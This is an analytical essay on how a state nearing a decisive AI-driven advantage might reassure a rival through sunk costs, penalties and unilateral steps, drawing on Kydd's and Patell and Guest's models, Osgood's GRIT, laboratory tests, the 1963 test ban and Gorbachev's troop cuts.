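In Kydd's game, only benign states take some steps, because a hostile state that cooperates also gives up a chance to cheat, whereas in Patell and Guest's model, benign and hostile states lose the same amount, m.

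Kydd's result is also hard to use when the later prize is very large. With trust at one third, a first step that matters as much as what follows (α = 1) separates the types, because α must be at least 0.67. If a new technology then makes the second round ten times as important, α for the same step falls to 0.1, and a hostile state will be willing to copy it. The step would have to be nearly seven times as large to separate the types again, and the state may have nothing that large to give up. Almost any sacrifice a government could make today is small compared with the prospect of lasting domination.

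### Penalties that restrain a hostile state

Tying hands works differently, because the leading state pays m only if it dominates its rival. With a penalty of 30, a hostile state still comes out 20 ahead by dominating, so it does. With a penalty of 60 it would end up 10 worse off, so it leaves the rival alone. The penalty holds a hostile state back only if

m ≥ V_D

A refundable deposit has to be at least as large as what a hostile state would gain by breaking its promise. Hostile and benign states then both make the promise, so the rival learns nothing about which type it faces (a pooling outcome). The rival is still safe, because even a hostile state does better by keeping its word. Patell and Guest think that when a state is near a decisive advantage, changing what it would gain from aggression is more promising than trying to prove its good character.

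They find that the types can still separate under one condition. A hostile state must fear leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival could catch up and threaten it in turn. The loss from leaving it unused is r. If r is 15 and the penalty is 70, a hostile state that makes the promise loses 15 by keeping it or 20 by breaking it. If it refuses to promise, the rival attacks and it loses 10, so it refuses and accepts war. A benign state has no such fear and makes the promise. Separation requires both r ≥ c and m ≥ V_D + c.

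The same change does not make sunk costs work as a signal, and it makes hand-tying work only under strange conditions. A hostile government must prefer fighting at once to holding back later, and the penalty must be even larger than the one that would have restrained it anyway.

It is harder to find anyone who could impose a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that can dominate them may no longer need their goodwill. Patell and Guest think such a state would still have some reason to keep its promise, since ruling over resentful countries may be less attractive than outgrowing them peacefully, but they doubt that this alone would be enough.

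Yoder is also sceptical, for reasons that don't depend on AI. Publics tend to value a reputation for firmness, and he cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Allies might object to a broken promise, but only if they sympathise with the rival and could do without the alliance. Kydd suggested that leaders could bind themselves by publicly embracing pacifism. Yoder replies that this would also constrain them in dealing with every other country, which could be dangerous even for a peaceful state.

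Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Makito Takei which found that the damage to a state's international reputation from breaking its word can make its assurances credible. But a dominant state would need that reputation less than any other state. If it deposited money with another party, the penalty would not depend on anyone's willingness to punish it. The deposit would still have to match the gain from domination, and a dominant state might be able to take it back by force.

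### When the rival prefers to wait

A rival does not need certainty to choose peace. Let h be the probability that the leading state is hostile and will dominate it. On average, waiting costs the rival h times 100, and war costs it 10 for sure. It therefore waits if h is no more than 10 divided by 100, or 10%. In general, it waits if

h ≤ c / V_B

Patell and Guest derive this threshold for a state whose aims might change, but the same payoffs produce the same threshold for any doubt about the state's intentions. The leading state has to bring the rival's estimate below the threshold, which can be much easier than proving that it is benign.

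Suppose the rival thinks there is a 15% chance that the state is hostile, and that all benign states and 60% of hostile ones would make a certain gesture. Seeing the gesture lowers the rival's estimate to 9.6%, just low enough to prevent war. If the rival had started at 50%, the same gesture would have lowered its estimate only to 37.5%, and it would still attack.

In the strict version of the model, all hostile states would copy any gesture whose burden they could bear, so the estimate would not change. Real hostile states may be less patient, since those with extreme aims tend to pursue them at once. A state that could have seized something and didn't is therefore somewhat less likely to be one of them. Formal work by Yoder and others suggests that when power is shifting, a rival usually learns enough from signals to avert full-scale preventive war between states with compatible aims. When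 the shift is large, though, the signals often don't fully distinguish these states from hostile ones, and the states still waste effort on lesser conflict.

The threshold rises with the harm the rival would suffer in a war. If it would lose 80 instead of 10, as it might in a war between nuclear powers, it would wait even if it thought hostility was 79% likely. But the rival can choose measures that harm it less than war. If sabotage would remove the danger just as surely and the rival would lose only 2, it would prefer sabotage to waiting whenever it put the chance of hostility above 2%. A leading state could therefore reassure its rival enough to prevent a war and still have to guard its data centres against sabotage.

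### Governments change

So far the leading state has been assumed to be permanently benign or permanently hostile. In practice, elections bring in new people and those already in office change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They think a rival may expect the state to become more aggressive, because no official has ever held the kind of power that a decisive advantage would give.

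A small risk at each change of government adds up. Suppose the rival is certain that the present government is benign, but thinks each new one has a 3% chance of being hostile. Over four changes, the chance that at least one hostile government takes office is about 11.5%. That is above the 10% threshold, so the rival would attack even though it fully trusts the present government.

Patell and Guest's model doesn't quite support their claim that this can make a hand-tying promise fail. If the penalty is larger than a hostile government's gain from domination, a government that turns hostile later has the same reason to keep the promise as one that was hostile all along. Their argument holds if the promise worked only as evidence about the people then in charge, or if a later government wants domination enough to accept the penalty. Restraint is therefore least reliable over time when it depends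 on the character of the present leadership.

Penalties can also weaken with time. In a passage that Yoder quotes, Fearon observed that a public commitment binds the leader who made it more tightly than it binds successors who face different circumstances. He concluded that over the long run sunk costs may be "the only feasible options". But Patell and Guest's model implies that sunk-cost signals are the ones a hostile state on its way to dominance would be most willing to copy. If both arguments are right, a leading state needs to find penalties that do not depend on one leader's reputation or make domination harder to achieve.

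### Doubts about the advantage itself

The model's assumptions are deliberately severe. Without a preventive war, the leading state is certain to gain a permanent, decisive advantage, and such a war is certain to prevent this. Patell and Guest stress that a real adversary would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible and whether the United States is on course to get it.

These doubts fit easily into the payoffs, although the extension is not part of their model. Let q be the chance that the leading state gains its advantage, and s the chance that a preventive war would prevent this. The rival then waits if

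h ≤ c / (s × q × V_B)

| What the rival believes | It waits if the chance of hostility is at most |
|---|---|
| The advantage is certain and permanent, and war would stop it | 10% |
| The same, but the advantage is temporary and would cost the rival 40 instead of 100 | 25% |
| The advantage is permanent but has only a one in four chance of arriving, and war would stop it | 40% |
| The same, but war has only an even chance of stopping it | 80% |

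Doubt about whether a state will gain the advantage doesn't make a sunk cost any more informative. If the chance is one in four, a hostile state expects to gain 12.5 from the advantage instead of 50, so it will give up as much as 22.5 for peace, which is still more than the 10 a benign state will give up. The doubt helps because the rival needs less reassurance to begin with.

A temporary lead also helps because the rival needs the leading state to behave well only until the rival catches up, which leaves fewer chances for a hostile government to take office there. With two changes of government instead of four, the risk in the earlier example falls from 11.5% to 5.9%.

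The rival's doubts may not last, however. If AI systems improve quickly and its estimate of q rises from one in four to three in four, the threshold in the third row falls from 40% to about 13%. A rival that was content to wait could then change its mind, even though the leading state had done nothing to provoke it. But if sabotage works only early, as Pimpale argues, a rival that thinks it has missed its chance has less reason to strike.

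Patell and Guest's model also assumes that the leading state knows what its rival will regard as restraint. *Offsetting Uncertainty*, by Haynes and Yoder, examines issues on which states disagree about what counts as cooperation. In its formal model, this uncertainty encourages states to behave honestly, presumably because a hostile state cannot easily fake friendliness when it doesn't know what would look friendly. *Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) notes that if this is correct, states could readily overcome misplaced suspicion in a range of realistic conditions. The finding probably offers little reassurance here, because although governments can differ over whether a trade rule is cooperative, a hostile state knows that its rival would welcome seeing it lose the power to dominate.

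The rival can also improve its own position. Yoder describes limited containment, which a worried state applies whatever the other side does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. In the model, a rival that protects its nuclear forces reduces both V_D and V_B. If domination is then worth only 20 to a hostile state, a penalty of 20 is enough to restrain it. Yoder also suggests withdrawing from a region to see how the rising state behaves when nobody is holding it back. That test is sensible if the withdrawing state would lose only some influence by being wrong, but reckless if it could lose its independence.

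The last assumption matters most for unilateral restraint. In the model, the signal never affects the leading state's chance of gaining its advantage, but restraint in development can. Suppose the leading state slows its programme and its rival's estimate of q falls from one in two to one in four. If war would certainly prevent the advantage, the rival's threshold rises from 20% to 40%, even if it thinks no better of the leading state than before. This requires that the rival can see the slowdown and expects it to last, because a state that could resume at full speed next month has hardly reduced its chance of gaining the advantage.

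## How should a series of unilateral steps be arranged?

A rival can easily miss a single act of restraint or attribute it to a tight budget. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood instead proposed a series of such acts, a plan he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

Osgood saw that an arms race is a series of unilateral steps, in which each side builds missiles without waiting for a treaty and the other responds. He wanted to reverse this process. One state would take a small conciliatory step that did not endanger it, and would invite the other to respond. If the other did, the next step could be larger. Something similar happened in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other at close range and then withdrew a little at a time.

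In Kydd's model, states distrust each other because they lack information. Osgood thought frightened people also misuse the information they have. They see nothing wrong when their own side sends troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border, but treat the same act by the enemy as proof of wickedness. Stress makes this worse, because anxious people fall back on their strongest habits when they need a new idea. Osgood therefore wanted his steps to lower tension as well as supply evidence.

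### The rules

Sarah Bidgood, who studies nuclear diplomacy, notes that Osgood had expanded his rules to ten by 1980, with much more emphasis on protecting the state that goes first. Osgood gives his reasons for the rules in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983).

A state following GRIT always keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate with unacceptable damage, because with that protection it can take small risks elsewhere. It also keeps its conventional forces roughly equal to its rival's wherever the two armies face each other. Both armies can still shrink, and Osgood advised starting the cuts in the calmest regions and moving gradually to the tensest.

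The steps should grow if the rival reciprocates in good faith and otherwise continue at about the same size. They should also vary in kind and place. A state that cut only its submarines would end up weak at sea, and a rival under constant pressure in one area would have fewer ways to respond.

The state also has to break completely with its earlier policy. Osgood believed that a state shouldn't combine threats with promises, because each makes the other less believable. A government must therefore control a conciliatory campaign as tightly as it would a war, so that none of its own agencies undermines the message.

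The leading power announces each step some time before taking it, and presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Advance notice makes the step less alarming, and the stated policy helps the rival interpret it. The opening step must not be large or sudden, since the rival could take it for a loss of confidence and become more aggressive.

With each announcement, the state invites a response but leaves its form open. If it specified exactly what it wanted, the invitation would sound like a demand backed by a threat. Osgood also thought that nothing softens an opponent as much as its own decision to reciprocate.

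The state carries out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return. Osgood considered this the best evidence of sincerity. The state can accept the risk because it weighed it before announcing the step. It keeps taking steps for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond, because Osgood expected pressure on the rival to build up "like the steady pounding on a nail". The steps must also be as clear and easy to verify as possible, since suspicious governments misread even real actions. He hoped that obvious early steps would gradually reduce resistance to inspection.

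Another rule from the 1962 book appears in the Clinton St. Quarterly extracts (1987). The rival should be unable to predict what a step will be, or where and when it will happen, until the state announces it. Osgood compared the process to courtship, in which each side watches the other, sometimes leading and sometimes following.

Matthew Bunn's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013) describes GRIT's steps as small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary. Those aims conflict, because a hostile state can also safely take a small, easily reversed step.

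### A comparison with tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for games that the same players repeat. A player cooperates on the first move, then copies the other player's previous move. Like GRIT, it calls for a friendly first move and retaliation against exploitation.

Tit-for-tat works badly when a relationship is already hostile. If both sides copy each other's last move, and both last moves were hostile, the hostility never ends. One misunderstanding can also start a long exchange of retaliation between players who both wanted to cooperate. A state following GRIT can break the cycle because it keeps making conciliatory moves while its rival decides whether to reciprocate.

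This patience can lead to larger losses. Against a rival that never cooperates, a tit-for-tat player loses only on its first step and then protects itself, while a GRIT player that takes ten steps of the same size loses ten times as much. Osgood could accept this because each step is small and the state keeps its means of retaliation. A tit-for-tat player also doesn't announce its strategy, so the rival has to infer it from the moves alone.

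### Should the first step be small?

Osgood wanted to begin with small steps because they are safe. In Kydd's model, the rival learns nothing from a step that is too small, because a hostile state would take it too.

The following calculation uses the earlier payoffs to show how much this matters. It extends the model and is not one of Kydd's results. Suppose that trust is one in three, and that the two sides can each take a single step worth 0.8 of the larger question that follows. A hostile state that posed as benign would give up 0.8 for an expected prize of 0.67, leaving it 0.13 worse off, so it defects and reveals that it is hostile.

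If the same step is split into four steps of 0.2, and a benign state stops as soon as the other side cheats, a hostile state that poses as benign risks only 0.2 at the start. If it meets a benign partner, it profits from cooperation at each step and can still cheat at the end. On average, posing now leaves it 0.67 better off than cheating at once, so it goes along with the small steps without revealing that it is hostile. The split also helps a benign state, which would lose only 0.2 instead of 0.8 to a rival that cheated immediately.

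Bidgood cites a similar objection from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, who argues that nothing in GRIT ensures a rival that behaved well over small matters will do so over large ones, when it has more to gain by cheating.

Osgood's rule that steps should grow is a partial answer. In the model, a hostile state is willing to take larger steps as trust rises, so the steps in a series have to grow to remain informative. Eventually, the series must include giving up something that a hostile state would keep.

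The payoffs also suggest that a state reveals more about its intentions by how it acts after its rival responds than by its opening step. A benign state and a hostile one lose the same amount by taking a step that the rival ignores. But a rival that matches the step lowers its guard, and only a hostile state gives something up by not exploiting that.

Osgood expected small steps not only to provide evidence but also to change the rival's attitude as it responded, much as in the recent model in which cooperation gradually changes what the other side wants. If he was right, such steps can help even when a hostile state would have taken them too. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz doubted this in *Unilateral Initiatives* in the 1960s. He saw the Cold War as a clash of national interests that goodwill would not remove, and thought conciliatory steps might frighten people at home, such as workers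 in weapons factories. His objection is strongest when the two sides want incompatible things. Osgood's plan has a better chance when they have mostly misjudged each other, but a government has to choose its policy before it knows which is the case.

### What repetition and announcement add

Repetition gives each side something to lose by cheating. *Iterated Trust Kickstarters* describes two parties who each need to put a million dollars into a joint venture. If they put in $10 at a time, one that cheats gets $10 and loses everything the venture would have earned later. Lenders use the same method when they offer larger loans to borrowers who have repaid small ones.

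This protection works only while future exchanges are worth more than the gain from cheating once. It fails if one exchange is much larger than all the others, or if the cheater will no longer need a partner afterwards. Both conditions may hold for a state about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Repeated steps can also add up as evidence. Suppose a rival is initially 10% confident that a state is benign, and a benign state is one and a half times as likely as a hostile one to take each step. Five steps would raise that confidence to about 46% if each were independent evidence. But if a hostile state that faked the first step would always fake the other four, the first step would raise confidence to about 14% and the rest would add nothing. Osgood's advice to vary the steps helps because a state that can easily spare one weapon may find it harder to give up something in every area.

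A rival has little reason to believe an announcement until the state acts on it. But announcing a step in advance lets the rival know what to watch for, and it lets the state build a record of kept promises, which a silent cut cannot do. It also makes a failure to act more embarrassing. If a state quietly retires some bombers, its rival may conclude that the bombers were old. If the state says in March that they will be gone by June as part of a wider policy, the bombers may still have been old, but the rival can check whether the state keeps its word.

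### Laboratory tests of GRIT

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested GRIT with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against what appeared to be another person. Each in fact faced one of four programmed strategies:

| Strategy | How it played |
|---|---|
| GRIT | Stated its general intent, announced its choices and sometimes retaliated when exploited |
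| Competitive | Announced its choices in order to deceive |
| Tit-for-tat | Copied the other side's last move without any communication |
| Control | Cooperated half the time |

GRIT produced more cooperation than any of the other three strategies, from both groups and individuals. The group result is useful because governments make decisions in groups, and earlier research had found groups less conciliatory than individuals and at times less cooperative. In the last ten rounds, all four strategies cooperated every time without announcing it, so every subject received the same treatment. By the end of those rounds, GRIT's lead had vanished.

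The comparison with tit-for-tat is not quite fair, because only the GRIT player could explain itself, and its words may have mattered more than its moves. A later experiment tested the words separately by giving some subjects a handwritten note after the tenth round. One note was an unconditional promise, in effect "I will cooperate", with the explanation that this was how both players could earn the most points. The other was conditional, in effect "If you cooperate, I will". Both notes led to more cooperation than no note, and the unconditional promise worked better. This supports Osgood's rule against waiting for a bargain.

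A state that goes first also exposes itself to exploitation. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, varied this exposure in a game where 96 subjects chose before, after or at the same time as a programmed player. Subjects who chose last were in the position of a rival deciding how to respond to restraint that has already happened. In the experiment with the notes, the programmed player was exposed because it was predictable, cooperating in all of the last ten rounds. The unconditional promise had its greatest advantage in those rounds, when subjects could most easily have exploited the player who made it.

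The evidence on retaliation is weaker. In one experiment, subjects penalised an opponent who later promised to cooperate. Subjects who had received an equal penalty in return cooperated more after the promise than those who had received a disproportionate one. But the difference soon faded, and an opponent that had not retaliated at all did not do significantly worse.

Osgood recommended announcing the general policy and also giving notice before each step. In 1986, Lindskold and colleagues reported that the general announcement mattered but the notices before each step did not. Those notices may still be worthwhile between states, because a player in a laboratory learns at once what the other player has done, while a government may need weeks to work out why an army division is moving.

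All these experiments used programmed opponents, which limits what they can show. They tested whether people respond to GRIT when an opponent carries it out, but not whether leaders who fear the other side and must satisfy their generals would keep it up after a disappointment. When Yoder and Haynes had people play each other, about half the benign pairs failed to cooperate even in good conditions.

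In a doctoral thesis, Santa Barbara (1972) also studied pairs of real players. The pairs that reached high cooperation used a "cautious trust strategy", which combined cooperative signals with firmness. This strategy is close to Osgood's advice, and the players arrived at it without a programme. But they too played for small stakes and had nothing to verify.

### The Kennedy experiment

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called a series of American and Soviet gestures in 1963 "the Kennedy experiment". The two countries had tried restraint before. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, recount how the Soviet Union declared in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if nobody else tested. The United States and Britain joined the pause that autumn, and it lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resumed testing in September 1961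 during a crisis over Berlin.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy praised the Soviet people's achievements, recalled their losses in the Second World War and asked Americans to re-examine their own attitudes (Kennedy 1963, *American University Commencement*). He announced new talks in Moscow on a test ban. To show good faith, he declared that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and promised, "We will not be the first to resume."

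Five days later, by Osgood's account, Khrushchev welcomed the speech and announced that he had ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July, Khrushchev accepted a test ban that left out underground explosions. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

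This looks very much like GRIT, but Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers. But one listed copy came from a man in Michigan, and a book in a president's files is poor evidence that he read it. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until much later, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. If Bundy's account is right, the episode shows how a rival may answer a conciliatory step, but it did not test a planned series.

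The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It could go on testing underground, and it could resume atmospheric tests if any other country held them. The State Department's Office of the Historian lists the decisions of a meeting on test preparations held on 18 June, eight days after the speech. Its subjects included overseas atmospheric tests. Osgood would have approved of keeping the means to respond. By Kydd's standard, though, the pledge was weak evidence, because a hostile government could have made it too.

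Kennedy took a larger risk at home. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK's Strategy of Peace Speech*, one newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue". The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued in April that only tests in all environments could preserve American superiority, and the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty they opposed. Kennedy eventually won the Chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, but the treaty did little to slow weapons development.

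A rival explanation is that the main cause was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought the two countries close to nuclear war. That December, six months before the speech, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to drop his absolute opposition to inspections. He had also accepted an American and British proposal of April 1963 to send senior negotiators to Moscow. On this view, both leaders already wanted an agreement, and Kennedy was announcing talks that would have taken place anyway.

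The crisis cannot explain everything, however, because the talks remained stuck on inspections for months afterward. Moscow would allow two or three a year, while Washington wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy would consider as few as five. A ban that left out underground tests would have avoided the problem, and the United States had proposed one in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that Khrushchev rejected the idea out of hand until the late spring of 1963. They think that secret messages between the leaders, followed by Kennedy's speech, "broke the ice".

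According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. He said this the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, when compliments were easy to give. His change of position on 2 July is better evidence of the speech's effect, but he had other reasons for it. A limited ban spared him foreign inspectors, who he later wrote would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Harriman believed that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which was determined to test its own bomb.

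The Cuban crisis probably made both leaders want a settlement, and the speech and the secret messages probably helped them reach one that summer. The speech and the messages came too close together for anyone to separate their effects. The case therefore supports GRIT only modestly, and it gives weaker support to the idea that a first step that gave up little would reassure a rival that had not just been frightened by a crisis.

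The exchanges continued for a while after the treaty. Bunn lists reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, in troops at the front in Central Europe and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and notes that initiatives continued under President Johnson. But by the autumn of 1963 the process had begun to slow. In passages that Clinton St. Quarterly reproduces, Etzioni blames objections from allies (especially West Germany), the approaching election year, and the administration's worry that public hopes were too high. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives. Washington had to answer them or weaken the new mood, and it feared losing control of the process.

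## What did Gorbachev's unilateral cuts achieve?

In July 1985, four months after coming to power, Mikhail Gorbachev made an opening move similar to Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric tests. He announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons for five months. The Reagan administration refused to join him and treated the offer as propaganda. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, which American officials had not expected. The announcement didn't win over the incoming president, but it was harder to dismiss than the testing pause.

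The same leader took both steps, so comparing them helps show what made one more persuasive. The comparison is imperfect because American opinion of Gorbachev had already improved by 1988.

### The testing pause

The Soviet pause in nuclear testing began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It covered underground tests, the only kind the 1963 treaty still allowed. Gorbachev repeatedly extended it, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* recounts. In March 1986 he promised to continue until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Soviet government then declared the pause over, but Gorbachev revived it after the Chernobyl nuclear accident and later extended it to the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that by December 1986 the Soviet government had counted 24 American tests since the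 pause began and had warned that it could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely". The Soviet Union resumed testing early in 1987.

The timing made the pause in nuclear testing look like a small sacrifice. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, objected in *The Nuclear Test Resolution* that the Soviet Union had already finished its tests for 1985. Reagan also argued that Moscow was ahead in developing and modernising weapons, according to *Reagan not ready yet*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. If he was right, a freeze would have preserved a Soviet advantage, so a hostile Soviet government would have been as willing as a peaceful one to propose it.

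Washington also wanted better verification before it accepted any new limits. On the day of Gorbachev's announcement, the White House invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada (Reagan Library, 1985). That December, Gorbachev told Reagan that American inspectors could visit the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt in testing. Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, because Soviet governments had barred foreigners from their most sensitive installations for 25 years. The offer of access apparently interested American officials more than the pause did, which makes sense because a government planning to cheat would want to keep inspectors away.

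The White House still refused to stop testing in return for inspections. It said it needed tests to keep American weapons safe and reliable, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported. It might therefore have refused to join the pause even if it had trusted Gorbachev completely, so its refusal is weaker evidence that it disbelieved him than it first appears.

The pause also became more costly for Moscow with every American test. According to an American analysis in the Reagan Library, Gorbachev acknowledged in a television address that Soviet citizens who had written to him about the risk were "justified" in their alarm. By Kydd's logic, sixteen months of unanswered restraint should have been more persuasive than the first five. But Kydd found in his study of American opinion that the Soviet proposals of 1985 changed few minds, according to the summary in Walsh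 (2007), *Do States Play Signaling Games?*

The pause left the Soviet arsenal intact, and Moscow could end it whenever it liked. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists flexibility as an advantage of unilateral measures, but in this case it also made the pause less convincing.

### The speech of 7 December 1988

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Western critics complained that the treaty removed weapons that had deterred a Soviet invasion but left the Soviet advantage in conventional forces intact. Gorbachev's next step addressed that complaint.

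He announced it at the United Nations in New York. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988) printed the figures from the Soviet mission's English text:

| Forces affected | Announced reduction |
|---|---|
| All Soviet armed forces | 500,000 troops within two years |
| Soviet forces in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks, with six tank divisions withdrawn and disbanded by 1991 |
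| Soviet forces in the European Soviet Union and allied countries combined | 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft |

Some later accounts attribute the larger totals to Eastern Europe alone, which greatly exaggerates the withdrawal.

Gorbachev said the cuts did not depend on negotiations. Asked afterwards whether he wanted anything in return, he told reporters he hoped the United States and the Europeans would "also take certain steps", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev to Cut Troops* (1988). This was close to Osgood's advice to invite a response without dictating it.

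A surprise attack on Western Europe would have relied on forces already near the border, because NATO could have seen large reinforcements arriving from the Soviet Union and begun to mobilise. The attackers would have needed tanks to break through NATO's defences and special units to get them across rivers.

Gorbachev cut these forces much more steeply than the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* calculated from published estimates that the six divisions made up over 40 per cent of Soviet tank divisions in the region, while the 50,000 troops were only about a tenth of the troops there. Gorbachev also promised to withdraw assault landing and river-crossing units. The remaining divisions would lose so many tanks that they would become what he called "unambiguously defensive" in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*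 (1988).

These details were more informative than the headline figure. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation asked whether the 500,000 troops would come from combat-ready forces or from construction brigades. Cutting construction brigades would have offered little reassurance, because a government planning an invasion could also have done without them.

Gorbachev's cuts made a surprise attack harder without leaving the Soviet Union defenceless, since its side would still have the larger army. A British minister told Parliament that the cuts would reduce the lead of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, from about 3:1 in tanks and artillery to 2.5:1 (Hansard, 1988). In September 1989, American intelligence judged that the Pact could still attack but would need longer to prepare. The extra time mattered a great deal because NATO could use it to mobilise.

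### What the cuts cost him at home

Gorbachev kept the plan from most of his own government. He prepared the speech with a small circle of advisers, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research group that has published many of the Soviet records. On 3 November he told the full Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that he intended to make unilateral cuts, but gave no numbers. The defence minister was in the room, and Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev was clearly nervous.

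Gorbachev also refused to publish the Soviet defence budget. He told the Politburo that the country spent more than twice as much as the United States on its military, and that if this came out, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell". Publishing the budget might have made his cuts look like a way to save money.

Chernyaev warned Gorbachev to prepare for the officers who would have to retire early or move into temporary housing, but Gorbachev never fully took the advice. The National Security Archive links the resulting anger in the army to the failed coup against him in August 1991, although the cuts met little open resistance in the Politburo at first.

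Bowen (2021) argues in *Getting Your Message Across* that such political risk makes reassurance believable. He examined nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and thinks American officials looked for signs that a Soviet leader had endangered his own position by defying powerful groups such as the army. A leader who has done so cannot easily leave others to bear the consequences if the policy fails.

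Gorbachev's willingness to anger his generals was evidence that he was sincere, but it also gave Washington a reason to hold back. The generals might remove him and reverse the cuts, and the next leader might be less benign. Advisers to both Reagan and Bush worried about this, and in April 1989 the CIA warned that crises at home could lead to temporary reversals of Soviet policy.

### How American beliefs moved

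Reagan changed his mind about the Soviet Union before the troop cuts. In 1983 he had called it an "evil empire", but in Moscow in May 1988 he said those words belonged to "another time, another era". By then he and Gorbachev had met at four summits, the INF Treaty was ready to take effect, Gorbachev had released dissidents and relaxed censorship, and Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan, which they had invaded in 1979. According to Bowen, Reagan had come to trust Gorbachev personally but had not changed his view of communism.

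Two weeks before the speech, the intelligence agencies still did not expect large unilateral cuts. They predicted that Moscow would prefer to trade reductions with NATO, though it might withdraw a few troops for political effect, perhaps from Hungary. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, was testifying to senators as Gorbachev spoke. He admitted that if his analysts had predicted a cut of 500,000 a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". They had struggled to get a hearing for a prediction of 50,000 to 60,000.

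Reagan said history would regard the cut as significant if Moscow carried it out "speedily and in full", according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. President-elect George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev the same day on Governors Island in New York harbour. Gorbachev urged him to continue Reagan's policy, but Bush said he would need a little time to review the issues.

The review took months. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, said in January 1989 that Gorbachev was "interested in making trouble within the Western alliance". He later wrote that an early summit would have created a euphoria that weakened Western resolve. This fear had some basis. On the day of the speech, Italy's defence minister had complained to an American envoy that parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat". A hostile Soviet Union would also have wanted Western voters to relax,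 so Scowcroft could treat the speech's popularity as a reason for suspicion.

In April an American intelligence estimate recorded a disagreement among analysts. Some thought Moscow wanted "breathing space" and might become aggressive again once its economy recovered. Others thought Gorbachev had fundamentally rethought Soviet interests. Bush remained cautious in public, saying in May that a new relationship had to be earned because "promises are never enough".

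Gorbachev was keeping some of his promises. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan on 15 February 1989, as promised. An American diplomat had expected Moscow to meet that deadline, though he dismissed the Afghanistan proposals in Gorbachev's speech as neither new nor serious. The withdrawal was ambiguous evidence of peaceful intent, since the war had gone badly and leaving saved lives and money. But it showed that Gorbachev could meet a public commitment that other governments could check.

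In a secret directive in September, Bush's government said it wanted changes to Soviet forces and institutions "which can only be reversed at great cost". In October, American intelligence reported that the withdrawals from Eastern Europe were proceeding as promised and would significantly reduce Soviet combat capability there, but that most of them also made military sense.

In 1989, communist governments collapsed across Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Moscow had claimed a right to keep its allies communist by force. Gorbachev had told the United Nations that every country should have freedom of choice. His cuts left several hundred thousand Soviet troops in the region, but he did not use them to save the communist governments or to stop East Germany from opening the Berlin Wall in November.

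By not using force to keep its Eastern European allies in 1989, the Soviet Union gave up much more than it had by cutting six tank divisions. An expansionist government would have found it very hard to give up its buffer of allies just to look peaceful. Bowen finds that Bush began to reassess Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a few weeks after the Berlin Wall opened.

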